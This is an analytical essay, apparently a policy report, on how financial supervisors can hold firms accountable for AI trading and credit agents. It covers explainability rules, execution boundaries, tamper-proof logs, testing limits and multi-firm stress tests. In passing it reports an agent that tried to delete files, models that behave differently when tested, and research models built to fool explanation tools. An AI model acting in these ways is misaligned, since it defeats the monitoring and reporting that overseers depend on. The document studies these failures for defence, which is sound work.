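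The industry does not entirely share the officials' doubts about keeping a human in the loop. In October, Bowie (2026) wrote in *AI assistants for human overseers?* that speakers at a recent Bloomberg event had stressed the importance of human oversight. Bowie also asked how long that would last. The two sides may be thinking of different decisions. A £40 million sale that happens once a month deserves an hour of a person's full attention. The FSB cites approving a health insurance claim as a case where accuracy matters more than speed, and suggests that payments above a certain value should need human approval. The officials' doubts are about the thousands of smaller actions, which can add up to a large position without any of them reaching the threshold.

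### Answering for the decision to deploy

If nobody can approve every action, people can still be held accountable for their earlier decisions. Someone chose to use the agent, gave it permission to sell bonds and limited how much it could sell. A manager can explain the reasons for those decisions. The FSB says firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even when machines do most of the monitoring.

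Courts already hold firms responsible for what their AI systems do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It did not need to know why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

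That case was easy because the answer was plainly wrong and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Responsibility is harder to assign when a loss occurs although everyone was careful. Suppose the pension fund's manager limits the agent to selling £5 million of any one company's bonds a day and £20 million in total. Before releasing the agent, the manager tests it on 3,000 past cases and finds no serious errors, which gives 95% confidence that it gets fewer than one in 1,000 such cases badly wrong. Staff watch its trades, and the vendor has promised to announce any change to the model.

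Then a new accounting rule makes water companies' debts look larger. The agent misreads the accounts of four companies and sells £5 million of each company's bonds a day for two days. By the time staff are sure something is wrong, it has sold £40 million of bonds, all within its limits. Prices recover the following week, and buying the bonds back costs the fund £2.4 million, or 6%, more than it sold them for.

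It is hard to say that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. Arguably, the manager should have retested the agent when the accounting rule changed, since none of the 3,000 past cases used the new rule. But accounting rules, tax laws and the layout of company reports change often, and few people would have picked out this change in advance. Losing money on a trade is also not in itself a breach of regulation, so the Senior Managers regime might not apply. Unless the contract says otherwise or the trustees can prove negligence, nobody answers for the loss, and the members of the pension fund bear it.

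The members would also have borne the loss if a human trader had misread the accounts in good faith and stayed within the same limits. Investors accept that careful people make mistakes. Society could instead make firms compensate clients for their agents' errors, regardless of fault. Firms would then have a reason to set good limits even when no regulator could prove that their existing ones were unreasonable. They would also charge more. And because firms rarely have to compensate clients for a human trader's honest mistakes, they might stop using agents that make fewer mistakes than people do.

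The case becomes harder the next morning, when the manager has to decide whether to switch the agent back on. Before the loss, testing it on past cases was enough. Now the manager knows that it can sell four companies' bonds by mistake, and a second loss of the same kind would be much harder to defend. Cutting the limit to £1 million would make a repeat loss smaller. But to judge whether the agent is fit to trade at all, the manager needs to know whether it misread one accounting rule or misreads anything unfamiliar. So the reply still requires some diagnosis after a failure, though not an explanation of every decision.

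It also covers only the harm to the firm's own clients. Suppose thirty funds use the same model, and each manager has set the same sensible limits. When the accounting rule changes, the agents can sell £600 million of water bonds in a day, which could push the price down sharply for investors who have never used AI. All thirty managers could show that they took reasonable steps. None of them was responsible for the total, and none could have known it, because funds do not tell competitors their limits. Only a supervisor could add up the limits before the selling started, and it would have to ask each fund for them.

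## What explanation do supervisors ask for, and is it the right demand?

Most supervisory rules on models require each firm to understand and test its own, although supervisors could instead collect the limits of thirty funds and add them up. The rules are less demanding for generative models than a reader might expect, because the main US guidance excludes them, the main international guidance is voluntary, and the UK's principles largely let banks decide how much explanation is enough. Consumer credit law is the strictest, and may require a lender to give the true reasons for refusing a loan.

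Supervisors are right to demand explanations for those refused customers, but explanations are a poor way to control an agent that trades, because a firm can often give one that is convincing but false. It is harder to meet a demand for records and tests this way, and supervisors can do more with them.

### What the US guidance leaves out

For fifteen years, US bank supervisors used guidance known as SR 11-7 to tell banks to document their models, have independent staff validate them and keep checking that they worked. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates.

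A bank's logistic regression for loans and a neural network that scores borrowers both meet this definition. A rule to sell bonds when their rating falls below BBB− does not, because the guidance excludes deterministic rule-based processes that have no such theory behind them. Footnote 3 also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

The exclusion of rules does not cover every rule-based program. The portfolio insurance programs of 1987 followed readable rules, but those rules came from option pricing theory, so a similar program might count as a model today.

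Under footnote 3, banks should still use their own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover, including agents. A careful bank will probably apply much of SR 26-2 to its agents anyway, since it has the staff and procedures in place, but a less careful bank has no specific text to follow.

Some of the guidance would apply poorly to agents. Its central idea, kept from SR 11-7, is "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. They need independence and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. With the logistic regression, a challenger might ask why each missed payment counts for 0.9, refit the model without the recession years, and find that the number falls to 0.6. Challengers can question an agent's instructions, limits and test cases,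 but an agent has no single number like the 0.9 for them to question. If the vendor reveals little about the model, the bank's experts may not know enough to challenge it, even if they have independence and standing.

Even for the AI it covers, SR 26-2 does not require a full explanation. It says that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be less practical than measuring its interpretability or comparing it with other models. It also recommends outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. SR 26-2 says banks should consider the combined risk of models that depend on the same data or assumptions, but only within one bank, so this wouldn't reveal that twenty banks had bought the same component.

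The guidance is also not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, and they expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion of assets. But they can still act against violations of the law, or against unsafe practices caused by poor management of model risk. If an agent with no limits nearly bankrupted a bank, the exclusion in footnote 3 would do little to protect the bank from supervisors. The exclusion matters more before such a loss, because an examiner who thinks the agent is badly tested has no agreed standard to cite.

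The April changes also removed the most direct US text on explainability, a 2021 handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. According to the BIS paper *Managing explanations*, the handbook told examiners to consider whether banks took explainability into account when rating their models' risk. If a model's logic was hard to evaluate, someone had to decide whether it was explainable enough for its use. The OCC (2026) withdrew the handbook on the day SR 26-2 appeared.

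In the same announcement, the OCC said the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. A request for information only collects comments, so any US guidance on agents would have to come later.

### The UK's broader definition

The UK equivalent is SS1/23, a statement by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) that took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model, unlike the one in SR 26-2, allows qualitative output, so a language model that recommends "sell half" can count as a model. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions. Financial Institutions News reports that the PRA kept the statement neutral about technology but deliberately included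 factors relevant to AI.

SS1/23 describes explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A model that is hard to explain counts as more complex, which tends to raise its risk rating. A higher rating brings more demanding validation and documentation. *Managing explanations* calls this somewhat ironic, because the rules make explainability matter most for the models that lack it.

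Some banks worry about the effect on generative models. At the AI Consortium's June 2026 meeting, members said that generative systems often get a high rating under frameworks like SS1/23. If a bank rates its meeting-notes assistant as highly as its bond-trading agent, it has less time to examine the agent. A Consortium workshop suggested that banks consider mitigating factors, which might mean a lower rating for an assistant whose notes a person always checks. One member doubted that complexity alone should determine the rating, because banks have long experience of complex models. In this member's view, the unpredictability of the outputs is new.

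According to the Bank of England's minutes, the workshop also proposed an outcomes-based definition of explainability, focused on understanding decision-making and on whether systems behave as intended. The workshop's case study combined human approval, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), and records of decisions that an auditor could check. Members also wanted banks to govern the whole system instead of just the model. If a bank changes its agent's search tool, the agent may read different articles and make different trades, even though the model is the same. The Consortium planned to combine its members' conclusions in a final publication later in 2026.

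The definition is practical because a bank can supply what it requires. But it stretches the word "explainability" a long way. The pension fund could show its trustees the instructions, a complete log and 3,000 good test results, which under this definition would go far towards explaining the sale of the water bonds. The trustees would still not know why the agent sold the bonds. It would be clearer to say that the fund has good evidence about how the agent behaves but no explanation of this sale.

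The definition also depends on someone specifying what the system should do. This is easy for an assistant that checks whether call-centre staff read out a required warning, but much harder for the bond-trading agent.

The FCA has also moved towards judging results. Prickett (2026), in *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*, says the FCA's October examples urge firms to focus on consumer outcomes and resilience. This is natural for a regulator that protects customers, since customers who get a fair decision may not care how the model reached it, though those who are refused are more likely to ask.

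### Twelve voluntary practices

The FSB published the final version of its twelve practices on 15 October 2026. The first four apply to the whole firm and cover strategy, responsibilities, risk management and keeping up with changes in the technology. The other eight apply to particular systems and range from the first risk assessment and the choice of model, through data, testing and human oversight, to security and outside suppliers.

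The eighth practice covers explainability and transparency. As DIGIT paraphrases it, firms should understand how their AI systems produce outcomes, favour explainable models where appropriate, and add controls where transparency is limited. The first part sounds like a requirement that no language model could meet, but the third allows for firms using such models anyway, with controls to compensate.

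A pension fund could probably follow this practice and still let an agent trade. It might argue that no explainable model can read company accounts as well as the agent does, then cap the agent's sales at £5 million a day. A supervisor who disagreed would have to show that an explainable model was "appropriate", and under the practice the firm makes that judgement first.

The practices are not an international standard, and Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not write the consultation version to address the risks of frontier models, the most advanced ones, though some practices would help with them. The final version covers agents, documentation and suppliers in more detail. Although the guidance is voluntary, Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expects it to influence supervisors, and a bank that follows none of the twelve practices should probably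 be ready to explain why to its supervisor.

Other bodies are working on the same problem. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, produced a toolkit for supervisors in May 2026. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, then apply controls to match. Reliance is a useful addition because a simple model can do more damage than a complex one if nobody checks its output.

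National rules differ sharply on models bought from vendors. According to *Managing explanations*, a bank in the United Arab Emirates must not consider a vendor's model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. Read literally, this rule excludes every commercial language model from the uses it covers. Japan's principles allow a bank, if necessary, to validate a vendor's model with the best information available, which permits almost any model if the vendor discloses very little about it.

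### When a lender must give the true reason

The EU's AI Act makes some of these demands legally binding. It classes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting fraud. The developer must design the system to keep logs and produce output that a bank can interpret. A rejected applicant can ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

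Most of these duties would not apply to the sale of the water bonds, whenever it took place. In finance, the Act's high-risk list covers credit decisions about people and the pricing of their life and health insurance, but not trading. An agent that refuses someone a €500 loan would therefore face stricter rules on explanation than one that sells €500 million of bonds. That makes sense if the aim is to protect individuals' rights, but it does little for financial stability.

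Lenders in the EU already have a similar duty under data protection law. In Austria, a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found them not creditworthy enough. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people in this position can require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The Court said that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, might be enough.

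Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The official commentary on the rule says those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. This duty doesn't depend on SR 26-2, so banks must still meet it when they use generative models, which that guidance leaves out.

These laws require a faithful explanation, though none of them uses the term. When a bank's model writes its own refusal letters, a letter may mention only the applicant's debts even though a note about the branch manager's doubts tipped the decision. That letter gives the wrong reason, but the bank may not know it has broken the rule, because the debts are real and the letter reads well. Only a counterfactual test of the stated reasons would reveal the error.

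The duty is hard to enforce for the same reason. A customer has only the letter to go on, and a supervisor who reads 1,000 plausible letters learns little about which are true.

### Should better models be exempt from explanation?

*Managing explanations* argues that strict demands for explanation could keep banks and insurers from using better models. Under existing guidelines, a firm's board should understand its models, its documents should explain their logic, and its validators should check that they are conceptually sound. Banks can meet these expectations for a regression, but hardly for a language model with billions of parameters. CDBF, a Swiss source of legal commentary on banking, concludes that such rules, applied strictly, in effect prohibit the most advanced models.

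The paper proposes acknowledging that explainability and performance can conflict, and letting firms trade one for the other under certain conditions. Developers would first have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by testing both in very different scenarios. If the complex model predicted defaults no better, a bank would use the simpler one.

The second step goes further by letting supervisors waive part of the explainability standard for a model whose performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". The bank would have to add safeguards, such as frequent checks that the model's answers are stable, monitoring of its outputs, human oversight, and circuit breakers that stop it in extreme conditions. If the model could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would also have to be ready to stop using it quickly.

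The paper suggests a stricter limit for models that help set a bank's own capital requirement. Under the international Basel III standards, a bank's own models can reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement is based, to no less than 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. If the formula gives £100 billion and the bank's model gives £60 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion. At a basic requirement of 8%, it needs £5.8 billion of capital. If a supervisor set the floor at 85% for a model that nobody can explain, the bank would need £6.8 billion. The extra £1 billion would protect creditors if the model were wrong and give the bank a reason to find a model it could explain.

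Banks do not always have to trade accuracy for interpretability. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for data in neat columns, such as income, debts and missed payments, interpretable models are often about as accurate as black boxes. *Managing explanations* acknowledges a similar view from Canada. A bank that replaces an interpretable credit score with a language model may therefore lose the explanation without gaining accuracy. But no interpretable model is comparably good at reading a company's accounts and forty news articles, so the trade-off is sharpest for generative models.

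The proposed waiver helps least with language models. The paper would grant it only if the gap in explainability is limited, and a language model's gap is very wide. It concludes that firms may have to restrict such models to low-risk activities. The waiver would therefore be more useful to a bank with a good neural network for credit than to a fund with a bond-trading agent.

Requiring clearly better performance raises a further problem. A bank can show that a model did better on ten years of past loans, but systemic crises are so rare that those years may not include one. The waiver would then be based on the model's performance outside a crisis, when explanations matter least.

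A bank might accept a trade-off that a supervisor should question. For example, twenty banks might each make 100,000 loans of £10,000 and lose half of any loan that defaults. With a simple model, 3% of the loans default. A complex model cuts this to 2.6%, which saves each bank £2 million. But there is a 1 in 20 chance that the complex model contains an error that nobody can see, in which case 6% of the loans default and the bank loses £15 million more than with the simple model.

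On average, the complex model is still worth £1.15 million to each bank (0.95 × £2 million − 0.05 × £15 million), so each would choose it. If the banks use different complex models with unrelated errors, about one of them will lose £15 million. If they all buy the same model, the average is unchanged, but they have a 1 in 20 chance of losing £300 million together. The extra danger comes from the other banks' choices, so it doesn't appear in any one bank's comparison of the two models. A supervisor could reasonably grant the waiver to the first few banks and refuse it to the twentieth.

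One of the paper's safeguards is being ready to stop using a model quickly, but this could also cause trouble if many market-makers do it in the same hour. Firms would need to show that they can both switch the model off and keep trading by another method.

### Five requirements compared

Supervisors have more choices than demanding an explanation or doing without one. The table compares five requirements, which they could combine.

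| Requirement | Main cost | Who benefits most | Would a plausible but false explanation satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only interpretable models | Gives up tasks that need a complex model | Customers, validators and supervisors | No, because anyone can check it against the model |
| Explain decisions afterwards | Almost nothing if the model writes the explanation, much more if the firm tests it | Customers and managers | Yes, unless the firm has to test it |
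| Keep records that allow reconstruction | Long-term access to old versions of the model | Investigators and courts | No, but the records may not reveal the reason |
| Test outcomes | Finding the right answers to test against | Boards and supervisors | No, because the test ignores explanations |
| Ban some uses | Loses the benefits of those uses | Creditors and the wider public | No, but a firm could disguise a decision as a recommendation |

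**Requiring interpretable models** is the only option that gives everyone a complete explanation, and it need not exclude language models altogether. A bank could use one to read the water company's accounts and fill in a form with the interest rate on new debt, the cash balance and the next repayment date. A written rule would then determine whether to sell. If the model copied 7% as 5%, an employee could find the mistake by opening the accounts, which is easier than checking a judgement about credit quality.

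The drawback is that the rule can use only what is on the form. If the company's auditor resigns and the form has no box for auditors, the rule will ignore it, though an agent might have sold that afternoon. According to *Managing explanations*, the international association of insurance supervisors has suggested another compromise, in which insurers could use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. The complex model might flag the auditor's resignation, and a person would then decide whether to override the rule.

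Many firms already produce explanations of AI decisions after the fact, and these take little enough effort that supervisors could require one for every decision. They are also the easiest kind of explanation to get wrong. When language models explain a decision, they can leave out the factor that determined it, and the statistical tools that supervisors often recommend can also mislead.

In 2020, researchers led by Dylan Slack showed how to cheat these tools. The tools run a model on many slightly altered records, most of which don't resemble any real person's. The researchers built models that decided real cases by race or gender but used harmless factors when they detected an altered record. The tools often ranked a harmless factor as the most important one. A bank probably wouldn't go to this much trouble, but the experiment shows that a supervisor can't rely on a chart the bank has produced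 itself.

The requirement works much better if the firm has to test the explanation before using it. Suppose a bank refuses 20,000 applications a year and tests a random 500 of its letters. For each letter, it changes the fact given as the reason for refusal and runs the model 50 times on the altered file. At 50p a run, this costs £12,500, which is very little for a bank. If the change makes no difference in 100 of the 500 cases, roughly a fifth of all the letters probably give a reason that had little effect on the decision. A supervisor could set a maximum for that share, which would be far more useful than requiring letters to be "clear".

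To reconstruct an agent's decision, the firm needs to keep everything the agent read and wrote, its instructions and settings, the model version, and the permissions it had at the time. A summary is not enough, because whoever writes it has to guess what will matter later. Storing the full text costs very little, since a run of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes and a million such runs would fit on a phone.

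Keeping the model is harder, because a vendor may withdraw an old version long before a lawsuit or an investigation ends. The AI Act generally requires banks to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but a log without the model cannot show whether a different interest rate would have changed the decision. A supervisor could require that vendors store old versions for, say, five years and run them for investigators on request. Since most vendors are outside financial supervisors' authority, banks would in practice have to write this duty into their contracts with vendors. A small fund has little chance of negotiating such a term alone, but thirty funds with the same legal requirement might succeed.

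A plausible explanation alone cannot meet a demand for records, because the records must include everything else as well. Records can also show that an explanation is false. If the agent's explanation cites refinancing costs but the log shows that it never opened a document containing them, the fund knows at once that something is wrong. But even a complete record may not explain the decision, and it helps only after the harm has occurred.

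A supervisor could require a firm to show how often its agent makes serious mistakes, without asking for an explanation of how the agent reaches its decisions. Running 3,000 test cases at 50p each would cost £1,500. The firm would also need to know the right answers, and an expert who spent 20 minutes on each case would take 1,000 hours to work them out.

A bank can't always learn whether a decision was right. It finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. If the old system refused everyone with an estimated default risk above 20%, past data can't show whether a new model judges these applicants well. To find out, the bank could lend £2,000 each to 1,000 of them chosen at random. If 30% defaulted and the bank lost half of each of those loans, the test would cost about £300,000 before interest, and some borrowers would be left with debts they couldn't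 repay.

A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. A trading system that only holds long-dated bonds, for example, would do well for as long as interest rates were falling. Testing it on invented cases with rising rates would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to include them. This is the best argument for asking about a model's reasons even when its results are good, because an account of those reasons, true or not, can suggest cases to test.

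Supervisors can learn more from tests than firms can. If a supervisor gave every fund the same 500 invented companies and asked what its agent would do, the supervisor could see how often the agents agreed and whether they made the same mistakes. Explanations from individual funds would not reveal this. The agents might come to recognise a standard set of cases, so the supervisor would need to keep writing new ones.

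Banning a use is the simplest way to deal with a possible loss too large for any firm to cover. Few firms yet want agents to trade or make payments, so a ban on the most dangerous uses would do little harm today. It would do more harm if agents turned out to be better than people, and it would stop regulated firms from collecting the evidence that might justify lifting the ban.

A ban also needs a clear boundary. If the rule forbids AI agents to sell bonds without human approval, a firm can have an employee approve 400 sales a day without reading them. A limit on the size of sales is harder to evade because it applies no matter who formally makes the decision. For example, a supervisor could forbid any system to sell more than £20 million of bonds in a day unless the firm using it could explain the system's decisions or had passed an agreed set of tests.

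For the agent that sold the water bonds, the supervisor would rely mainly on records and outcome tests, with a cap on size in case they failed. A written explanation from the agent would be useful to the manager, but the supervisor should not count it as evidence of control. For a refused loan, the explanation comes first, because the applicant has a right to a reason and cannot use a test report. The lender should use an interpretable model where one is accurate enough, and otherwise should have to test its explanations.

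### The industry's case for principles

Large firms would mostly prefer supervisors not to prescribe any of this in detail. The GFMA (2026), a trade association for firms in global markets, favoured principles over detailed rules in its July response to the FSB.

The best reason for supervisors to set principles rather than prescribe methods is the pace of change. SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, during which AI in banking went from regressions to agents. If supervisors had required in 2022 that every AI decision come with a chart of Shapley values, banks would now be producing charts about single words in news articles, which would satisfy the rule without helping anyone understand the decisions. A principle such as "understand the limits of your model" would still apply.

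Detailed rules can also discourage firms from looking for better methods, since a firm that has produced the required document has little reason to do more. A method that suits an insurer's claims assistant may also be useless for a trading agent.

But firms also want certainty, and principles provide less of it. TheCityUK, which promotes Britain's financial industry, told the FCA that its members needed clarity on how existing rules apply to particular uses of AI. Some members wanted the regulator to publish non-binding examples, while others thought any further guidance should address only problems supported by good evidence.

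Vague supervisory expectations can slow careful firms the most. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that, in meetings UK authorities held with firms in late 2025, cautious risk departments and traditional validation methods were found to be delaying AI projects. Firms wanted updated expectations about testing and outcomes. A bank whose validators insist on understanding a language model as they would a regression may never approve it, while a bolder competitor may approve one after a few good results.

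The Mills Review, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance, kept to the principles-based approach. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the Senior Managers regime will stay as it is, and so will the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers. But the law firm expects more clarity on how both apply to autonomous AI.

The industry's argument is strong on how a firm should test or explain its models, where methods are improving and nobody yet knows which will work best. It is weaker on what a firm should record, because a supervisor can compare firms only if they keep the same information in the same form. One fund might reasonably log its model by version number, another by the vendor's brand name and a third just as "AI assistant". A supervisor who wanted to know how many of the thirty funds were running the same model when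 the water bonds fell would then have to ask each fund, and some would be unable to find out.

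## What can be monitored when the reasoning cannot be read?

A firm that can't explain why its agent sold water bonds can still record how much the agent sold, which version of the model it ran and how close it came to its limits. These records reduce harm only if someone sees them in time and already knows how to respond. Staff inside a firm can watch one agent closely. Supervisors can compare agents at many firms, and exchanges can halt trading for everyone, though neither knows much about any single decision. Controls inside firms are the most advanced. Most methods for comparing firms are still proposals, although these comparisons are needed to detect when many agents are about to make the same mistake.

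### Software between the agent and the market

The pension fund can put an execution boundary between its agent and the trading system instead of giving the agent the system's password. The Bank of England's minutes of the AI Consortium's June 2026 meeting define such boundaries as controls that separate a language model's probabilistic reasoning from a system's deterministic actions.

The agent outputs a request, such as "sell £4 million of this bond at 97 or better". A short rule-based program checks that the bond is on the fund's list, that the price is close to the last trade and that the sale would not break a limit. If the request passes, the program sends the order. If it fails, the program rejects it and alerts the risk team. The program does not use the agent's reasoning, so even a persuasive argument for selling £40 million at once would not affect the result.

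The limits should cover the fund's total exposure as well as single orders. A cap of £5 million a day only slows the agent down. If the program also requires a person's approval once sales of one company's bonds reach £15 million in a month, the selling stops after three days. The program should also count other trades that reduce the fund's exposure in much the same way. An agent that can't sell more of a water company's bonds might instead buy insurance against the company's default.

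Members of the Consortium thought firms already had most of the technology for such guardrails, though they disagreed about what to call it (some use "harness" for the software that runs a model and connects it to other systems). The main weakness of these guardrails is that they can't detect a bad sale that stays within the limits. A cap of £100,000 a day would make every mistake harmless but the agent nearly useless.

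The fund should keep its log where the agent can't alter it, since an insurer's testers have already seen an agent try to delete files. The log should include instructions, outputs and the model version, but Business Quarter notes that institutions will also need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. This can be hard to work out afterwards if a research agent passed a suggestion to a trading agent, which then sent the request.

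### Trial runs and alarms

The fund can run the agent alongside its existing process before letting it trade. The agent reads the same documents as the staff and makes decisions, but nobody carries them out. If it reviews 250 bonds a day for 120 trading days, the fund gets 30,000 decisions to compare with its own. Reviewing them all at 20 minutes each would take an expert 10,000 hours. If the agent and the staff disagree on 2% of them, the expert can review only those 600 cases in 200 hours.

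This saves a lot of work, but it misses every case where the agent and the staff make the same mistake. The agent's simulated sales also don't move prices, so the trial can't show how the agent responds to a price fall it helped cause.

Once the agent is trading, the fund can set an alarm for changes in its behaviour. Suppose the agent normally sells 2% of the 250 bonds each day, or about five, and the alarm goes off if it sells twelve or more. If the decisions are independent, chance alone will trigger the alarm about once in 200 trading days. If an update to the model triples the rate of selling, the alarm has an 82% chance of going off on the first day. If the update raises the rate by only half, the alarm will take about 13 trading days on average to go off, and the agent will have made more than 30 extra sales by then.

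The alarm will also go off on a day of bad news, when more selling may be right. To tell bad news from a change in the agent, the fund can save 200 old cases and run the agent on them every morning before the market opens. At 50p a run, this costs £100 a day. Perhaps four decisions usually differ from the day before by chance. If 30 differ one morning, the model or its settings have probably changed, and the fund finds out before the agent trades. If the old cases come out as usual but live sales triple, the cause is more likely to be in the day's documents.

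### How much can testing prove?

A bank that tests an agent on 3,000 independent cases and finds no serious failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean tests.)

If the agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, a rate of 0.1% still means ten serious failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but these tests can't show that.

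The limit also holds only if the cases are independent. The bank may have made its 3,000 cases by rewriting the accounts of 100 companies in 30 ways each. If the agent's mistakes depend on the company and not on the wording, the bank has effectively run only 100 tests. The limit is then about 3%, or 300 failures a day.

Clean tests are weaker evidence about a crisis that differs from most of the tested cases. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 cases come from periods of market stress. Even if the system passes all 30, its failure rate under stress could still be as high as 9.5%. On a day when all 10,000 decisions involve stressed markets, that could mean up to 950 failures. Even this limit assumes that the next crisis resembles the 30 cases.

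An average failure rate can also hide failures that happen at the same time. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day, and gets them all wrong on one day in 1,000 but all right on the others, has the same 0.1% failure rate as an agent that makes ten unrelated mistakes every day. Ten mistakes a day may be tolerable for the bank's customers, but 10,000 mistakes on the day that an accounting rule changes are far more dangerous for the financial system, particularly if other banks use the same model. A bank should therefore use its test results to set limits, and should not remove them just because the agent has a clean record.

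### Deciding in advance what to do

Members of one of the Consortium's workshops studied where traditional risk management stops working for new kinds of AI system. The systems failed in similar ways, so the members proposed four steps that any firm could follow. According to the Bank of England's minutes, a firm should identify the type of failure, detect it through signals staff can observe, work out the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen beforehand.

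The table applies these steps to the pension fund's agent. The failures and thresholds are invented.

| Failure | Signal | Minimum evidence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor has changed the model | More than ten of the 200 saved cases change overnight | The old and new versions' answers | Return to the old version, or stop the agent |
| The agent misreads a new accounting rule | Several sales in one industry without a downgrade | Its decisions on the original accounts and on a restated version | Block sales in that industry |
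| The agent follows other sellers | Its sales rise soon after prices fall | Its decisions with the day's prices removed | Cut its limits on days when prices fall sharply |
| The execution boundary has a fault | The exchange's list of orders differs from the fund's | Both lists | Use the kill switch |

The fund can collect all the evidence in the table without reading the model's reasoning. But for the accounting rule this could take a day, because someone has to restate the accounts. The fund should therefore apply the control as soon as it sees the signal and diagnose the problem afterwards. Blocking sales in one industry does little harm if the alarm is false, and the agent can keep managing the other bonds.

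Many failures won't fit any row. If the agent does something nobody anticipated, staff may notice only because the fund is losing money. The four steps help most with failures a firm can imagine, so the Consortium's interest in wargaming seems sensible. In a wargame, some staff invent a problem, such as accounts in an unfamiliar format, and others have to detect and contain it.

### Comparing one firm with another

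Another workshop at the same meeting suggested that supervisors spend less time on whether each firm can use its systems safely and more on whether anyone can observe, test and contain all the firms' systems together.

Supervisors could begin with a register of who uses which model. From 2027, UK firms will have to give regulators more detailed information about the outside suppliers they rely on, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. The register would need to list each model's version, what it is used for and the limits on its trades. Supervisors could then see that the thirty funds' limits add up to £600 million of water bonds a day, twice what dealers can absorb, and ask the funds to lower those limits long before anyone sells.

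A register can miss shared models when a vendor builds its product on another company's model and doesn't tell its customers. It may also understate the risk of firms acting alike, because capable models from different companies seem to trade alike. Firms may also come to treat a list of familiar models as a list of approved ones. Adrian wants authorities to map firms' dependence on AI, but warns them against favouring a small set of providers, since that would make firms' behaviour more similar.

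Incident reports would reveal errors that are too rare for one firm to recognise. Suppose a model misreads one set of accounts in 10,000. A fund that reviews 250 bonds a day will encounter the error about once in 40 trading days, and has a 78% chance of not encountering it in a given fortnight. Thirty such funds would together encounter it about seven or eight times in that fortnight. If they all reported to the same place, a supervisor might notice that every case involved negative numbers in brackets, and could warn the funds and the vendor.

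Consortium members suggested standardising reports of AI incidents, and some proposed that firms voluntarily report their systems' outputs. Under a voluntary scheme, the firms that report most may look the least competent. Firms also can't report failures they haven't noticed. The supervisor could reduce both problems by asking every fund for the same simple counts, such as how many requests the execution boundary blocked.

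The most informative measure would be to run one stress scenario on many firms' agents. A supervisor might give the agents of 100 funds the same news of a 5% fall in water bonds and a change in accounting rules. The agents would send their orders to the supervisor instead of the market. If their sell orders exceeded their buy orders by £200 million, the supervisor would estimate how far this would lower the price, give the agents the new price and collect the next round of orders.

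If each round produces half as much selling as the one before, total selling comes to £400 million (200 + 100 + 50 and so on). If each round produces 80% as much, the total is £1 billion. If each produces more than 100%, selling grows until other investors step in or the funds run out of bonds. The supervisor would learn whether the agents calm a shock or amplify it, without needing them to explain their decisions. Because the agents' answers vary, the supervisor should repeat the exercise perhaps 50 times.

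Breeden says the Bank of England already has experience of multi-round simulations, in which firms learn what others have done and respond. Project Logos uses agents that researchers build, so it can't replace testing the agents that firms use.

Breeden also cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real life. So a supervisor could hide the invented companies among real ones and deliver them through the fund's usual data feed. A simulated market crash would be harder to disguise, since an agent can look up whether prices have really fallen. The exercise should include the agents' managers, because many would probably switch their agents off halfway through.

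### The dispute over "wait and see"

Parliament's Treasury Committee and the Bank of England disagree about whether supervisors are doing enough of this work. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reports that the committee urged the Bank and the FCA to start running AI-specific stress tests instead of waiting to see what happens. A few months earlier, Hall had told the committee that the job at the moment was to monitor. According to Commons, Hall said the Bank would usually raise a concern first with the firms involved and then with regulators.

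Breeden rejected the Committee's criticism in a letter but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable. The Bank was using scenarios to explore how AI might affect the economy and markets, adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, and working on simulations of trading agents. It had also made AI a supervisory priority for 2026. The letter did not commit the Bank to a separate AI stress test for firms.

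I think both sides have a point. The Bank is clearly acting, and there would be little to test yet because few firms let agents trade. But the activities in Breeden's letter are mostly surveys, meetings and the Bank's own models. The Bank can use these to learn how many firms use agents, but not how those agents would behave during the same market shock. Firms could also give their agents more authority much faster than a supervisor could design a test.

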